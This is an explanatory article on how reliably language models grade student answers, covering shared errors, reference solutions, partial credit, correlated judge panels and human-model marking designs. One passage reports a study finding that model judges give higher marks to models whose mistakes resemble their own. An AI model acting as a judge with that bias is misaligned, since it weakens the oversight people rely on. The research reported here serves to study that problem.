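|---|---|---|
| Grader's own answer is right | Accepted, correctly | Rejected, correctly |
| Grader's own answer is wrong | Rejected, wrongly | Accepted, wrongly, if both made the same mistake; otherwise rejected |

A grader that shares the students' most common mistake is both less accurate and harder to catch than one that makes a rarer mistake. On the ball item, 40 of 100 students were right, 45 chose "zero" and 9 chose "it depends on the ball's mass". A grader that treats the mass answer as correct rejects the 40 right answers and accepts those 9, which makes 49 wrong marks. The class average falls from 40% to 9%, and a teacher would probably notice. A grader that treats "zero" as correct makes 85 wrong marks, but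 the class average comes out at 45%, which looks normal.

If the model solves the question afresh for each student, the expected share of wrong marks is

e × (r + s)

where e is the chance that the model's own answer is wrong, r is the share of students who are right, and s is the share who make the model's mistake. With e = 0.2 and the mass answer, this is 0.2 × (0.40 + 0.09), or about 10 wrong marks per 100 students. If the model's mistake is stable, like GPT-5.2's on the Trento drone item, e is close to 1 and nearly every student who was right loses the mark.

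Overlap between the student's mistakes and the grader's can also change the student's total. Suppose a student gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the grader, which would get 90 right, marks each answer by whether it matches its own. If the grader's ten misses all fall on questions the student got right, the student's mark drops to 50. If they all fall on questions the student missed, and the two share the same wrong answer on six of them, the mark rises to 66. Kim and colleagues used this matching rule with one model judging the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and they underrated more accurate ones because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

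### Whether a model grades worse what it cannot solve

A model used as a grader reads the student's reasoning, which might lead it to the right answer. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, tested the link between solving and grading directly. GPT-4 and GPT-5 attempted 800 maths problems. In a separate task, they read a worked solution to each problem and had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. Both models graded far better on problems they had solved. On the harder of two problem sets, GPT-5 assessed 70.5% of the solutions correctly when it had solved the problem and 24.6% when it had not.

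These figures are weaker evidence than they look. When a solution contained an error, the models identified the step where it occurred only 5% to 10% of the time, and when it contained none, they usually said so. The published figures imply that about 48% of the solutions in the easier set and 39% in the harder set were free of errors. A grader that approved everything would therefore have scored about the same as GPT-5, which scored 49% and 39%. Easy problems are more likely to have a correct worked solution, and GPT-5 is more likely to solve them, so even a grader that approved everything would seem to grade better on the problems it could solve.

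The low rate of finding errors may be partly due to how steps are numbered. The benchmark counts steps from 0. On one trigonometry problem, GPT-4 objected to the same false claim as the human annotator but lost the point because it called it step 3 instead of step 2. For solutions that contain an error, scoring the explanation instead of the step number would be a better test.

An earlier study, *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (2024), also found that GPT-4 graded physics problems better when it could solve them. It argued that a mark scheme should remove this dependence, because the model can then compare the student's answer with the scheme instead of solving the problem.

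Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested how reference solutions affect grading by models. They had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. An older model had written the answers, so they may not contain the mistakes students make. Official solutions made the marks more accurate. When given a false solution, the models followed it and their marks became less accurate, although the ranking of the answers stayed intact. A reference solution can thus prevent some of a model's grading mistakes, but errors in the solution can carry over into students' marks.

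### Half-right answers

Even a model that never makes the mistakes students make may misjudge how much credit an incomplete answer deserves. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses*, a graduate and an undergraduate assistant gave the same rating 87% of the time on one part of the rubric and 95% on the other, while the graduate assistant and the model agreed 67% and 82% of the time, respectively. The model often spotted real errors but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's.

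Instructions about partial credit can change the marks more than the choice of model does. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, graded a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. A short preamble telling the model to be strict raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 points out of 35, and three of them stopped grading altogether. The instruction "never give partial credit" alone made two of the three models they examined more closely stop grading. For maths exams, *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) found that a lenient partial-credit policy brought every model family's marks closer to the instructor's, though it did not always improve the ranking of students.

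The average mark can hide these problems. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) turned three multiple-choice items from an energy and momentum inventory into written questions and had GPT-4o grade more than 1,100 students' answers. GPT-4o gave full marks to 33%, 27% and 45% of the answers, and a human grader gave full marks to 34%, 30% and 45% of a random sample of 231. The model was slightly stricter on two questions, but with a sample that size the human figures are uncertain by about six points either way.

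The two graders agreed less closely on individual students. On the second question, their kappa was 0.65, which, with full-mark rates of 27% and 30%, means they disagreed on about one answer in seven. Roughly 9% of students would have lost full marks if the model had graded them, and 6% would have gained them.

### The same models as candidates and as judges

Law essays leave more room for interpretation than physics explanations. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) used models as both candidates and graders on a mock Thai bar exam. Eight models and 42 law students and practitioners preparing for the bar answered three essay questions. The examiners did not know that any candidate was a model. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people 12.0. Three models and 15 people reached the pass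 mark of 15. The models did better than the people on two questions, but on the third, about partners' liability to outsiders, they averaged 3.0 out of 10 and the people 3.9.

Three examiners and 26 models then graded the same 15 answers. All had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer. Both groups agreed fairly well on 12 of the answers. In the other three, the candidate reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the code that decides the case, and the grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

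None of the 26 models consistently graded like the strict examiner. On the three disputed answers, 22 models averaged more than 5 points, three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.3. The researchers conclude that models converge on the majority reading, but the agreement is loose, since those 22 averages range from 5.2 to 8.5. With only three examiners in the comparison, a third of all Thai examiners could share the strict reading, or very few could.

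Some smaller models graded partial understanding crudely. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8 because their final conclusions were right.

The researchers also conclude that a model's exam result does not predict how it judges. Their evidence concerns which side of the dispute each model leans towards, not how well it grades. When each model's correlations with the three examiners' marks are averaged, the three models with the best exam results also have the highest averages, at 0.68, 0.64 and 0.57. Across the eight models that both sat the exam and graded, this average has a correlation of 0.68 with the exam score. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.94, so the question stays open. The models also had the model answer to refer to when grading, which should have weakened any link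 between exam score and grading ability.

### Strictness by model and by topic

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points may not correct a model's marks, because its strictness can vary by topic. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared an instructor's marks on 3,041 answers to computer science questions with those of three inexpensive models, which had the instructor's ideal answers. On a 10-point scale, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.55 points below the instructor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.06 above and Qwen-flash 1.28 above. But DeepSeek was 1.16 points too strict on software architecture and 0.32 too lenient on the web framework Spring Boot. Adding 0.55 points to all its marks would make it even more lenient on Spring Boot.

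The many-facet Rasch model, a relative of item response theory, formalises the correction:

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

One formula calculates the chance that a grader awards a given mark from the quality of the answer, the difficulty of the criterion, the grader's severity and the extra difficulty of reaching that mark. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used this formula to place nine models and thousands of people on one scale for rating hate speech. An exam board could estimate each grader's severity from a shared set of answers and adjust the marks to remove its effect. However, the formula assumes that a grader is equally severe on every topic, so DeepSeek would need a separate severity estimate for each.

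The models in Zhao's study also split each mark into scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology. These scores correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99, so the three together gave little more information than one.

The models were weakest at diagnosing poor answers. Where the instructor gave 0 to 2 points, 31.5% of the instructor's comments pointed out a misconception, compared with 5% to 7% of the models'. The researchers identified misconceptions roughly, by searching for word stems such as "confus" and "incorrect". Across all answers, the figures were 15% for the instructor and 5% to 7% for the models. Much of that gap may reflect length, because the instructor wrote about twice as many words per comment. Length cannot explain the gap on the weakest answers, where the instructor's comments tended to be shorter.

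### Why three model graders are not three examiners

Combining several graders helps when their mistakes differ. If three graders each misgrade 10% of answers independently, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If half of each grader's mistakes instead come from a flaw all three share, so that they all misgrade the same 5% of answers, the majority is wrong on about 5.8%. Adding more graders with the same flaw cannot bring this below 5%.

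When two models both answered a four-option question wrongly in Kim and colleagues' analysis, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The study's regression puts this at about 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds about two percentage points on these questions, and nearly seven in the study's larger set of models. A panel of graders made up of the best model from each of three companies is therefore less independent than it seems, though some of the agreement between accurate models may come from faulty answer keys.

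Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to account for which wrong answer each model gives and the probability it assigns to that answer. Nine open models then judged other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

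Among the 130 open models in the same study, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. The study did not include students, but a student who has copied from a model, or learned a wrong idea from one, may share its mistakes. A similar model would then grade that student leniently.

Having several models vote also does not remove the errors they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 wrong verdicts by a specialised judging model on answers to health questions. Three general models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent judges. The median verdict of the three also repeated 73 of the 84 errors that another specialised model had made with high confidence.

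High agreement between models doesn't guarantee accurate marks either. In the Thai study, agreement among the three examiners was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Replacing the strict examiner with Claude 4.6 Opus raised it to 0.72. This shows that the remaining graders interpreted the rules similarly, but not that the strict examiner was wrong.

### What human graders get wrong

All these studies use human marks as the standard, though those marks are far from perfect. Yeadon's three human markers all agreed on 77% of the physics answers, most of which were worth only one or two marks. When the teaching assistants in the proof course disagreed, it was mostly because one of them had missed an error, whereas the model tended to penalise errors too heavily. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on fatigue among human markers,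 drift in their standards over time and the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others.

Model graders can look better than people without being better. Habibullah and colleagues report that their best set-up had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. The result depends on which scores the graders are compared with. Two people who differ by 2.61 points are each only about 1.3 points from their own average, so a model that is 1.64 points from that average is further from it than either person. It would be fairer to compare both the model and the second grader with the first grader. The set-up was also the best of 171, so its low error will be partly due to luck.

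When human marks are unreliable, a model's low correlation with them is weak evidence that the model grades badly. In Yeadon's study, the models' rankings of 55 sets of physics essays were almost unrelated to the human rankings, even after the researchers had shown the models marked examples and the models' average mark had moved close to the human average. The human markers could be partly responsible. The rank correlation was above 0.83 for plots that students produced with code, where quality is easier to define.

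### Combining a person and a model

Some ways of combining a human marker with a model save far more work than others, and they leave different mistakes uncorrected. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the only marker, as Yeadon and colleagues note, and the EU's AI Act classes the evaluation of learning outcomes as a high-risk use of AI. The table covers 1,000 answers marked either right or wrong. It assumes that a person marks 50 incorrectly and a model 100, and that whoever settles a disagreement always gets it right.

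| Design | Answers people read | Wrong marks left if mistakes are unrelated | Wrong marks left if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One person | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Two models, a person settles disagreements | 100 to 180 | 10 | 50 |
| A person and a model, a second person settles disagreements | 1,100 to 1,140 | 5 | 25 |

In the last row, "half" means half of the person's mistakes. Two models with a human referee look like the best value if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but the evidence above suggests that many are shared. A person and a model who make mistakes on different answers catch more of each other's errors, so the difference between human and model mistakes is an advantage here. But the person has to mark before seeing the model's mark, or the two may share mistakes.

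*Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) looked for models that were always strict or always lenient, which could reduce the amount of grading left to people. An answer that a strict model accepted would probably be right, and one that a lenient model rejected would probably be wrong, so people would only have to read the rest. The study found no such stable tendencies in the models it tested.

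Another design divides grading between models and people by type of answer. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) recommends giving models the simple questions with explicit rubrics and people the questions that require structural reasoning or interpreting the student's intent. It warns that a working command may get a zero because its wording differs from the expected one. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) would divide the work answer by answer, because some models get much worse on hard-to-grade answers than others with similar average accuracy. This requires recognising hard answers in advance, and a model that confidently misreads a drawing gives no warning. Running the model several times on each question beforehand, as a tutor's exercises also require, would at least show which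 questions it cannot solve.

A model can also replace one member of a marking panel. Baumartz and colleagues tried 523 combinations of model and prompt on 631 German students' responses in economics and medicine. Replacing one human rater with the best combination kept or raised the panel's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. That combination would probably do somewhat worse on new responses, because they picked it from so many. A model that always sides with the majority also raises agreement, even where the minority has good reason to disagree.

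Asking a model to check its own marking is the easiest safeguard but probably the weakest. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce answers and then judge them. The models that agreed with themselves most often were also more prone to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified in medical answers. When a model confirms its own mark, it may therefore only be repeating a mistake.

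People can contribute most before the marking starts. The Thai examiners and models agreed where the rules were explicit but disagreed about an omission that the rules did not mention. Examiners who mark a small sample first would find such gaps. They could then decide together how many marks, if any, to deduct for a missing section number, and add the decision to the rules for every grader.
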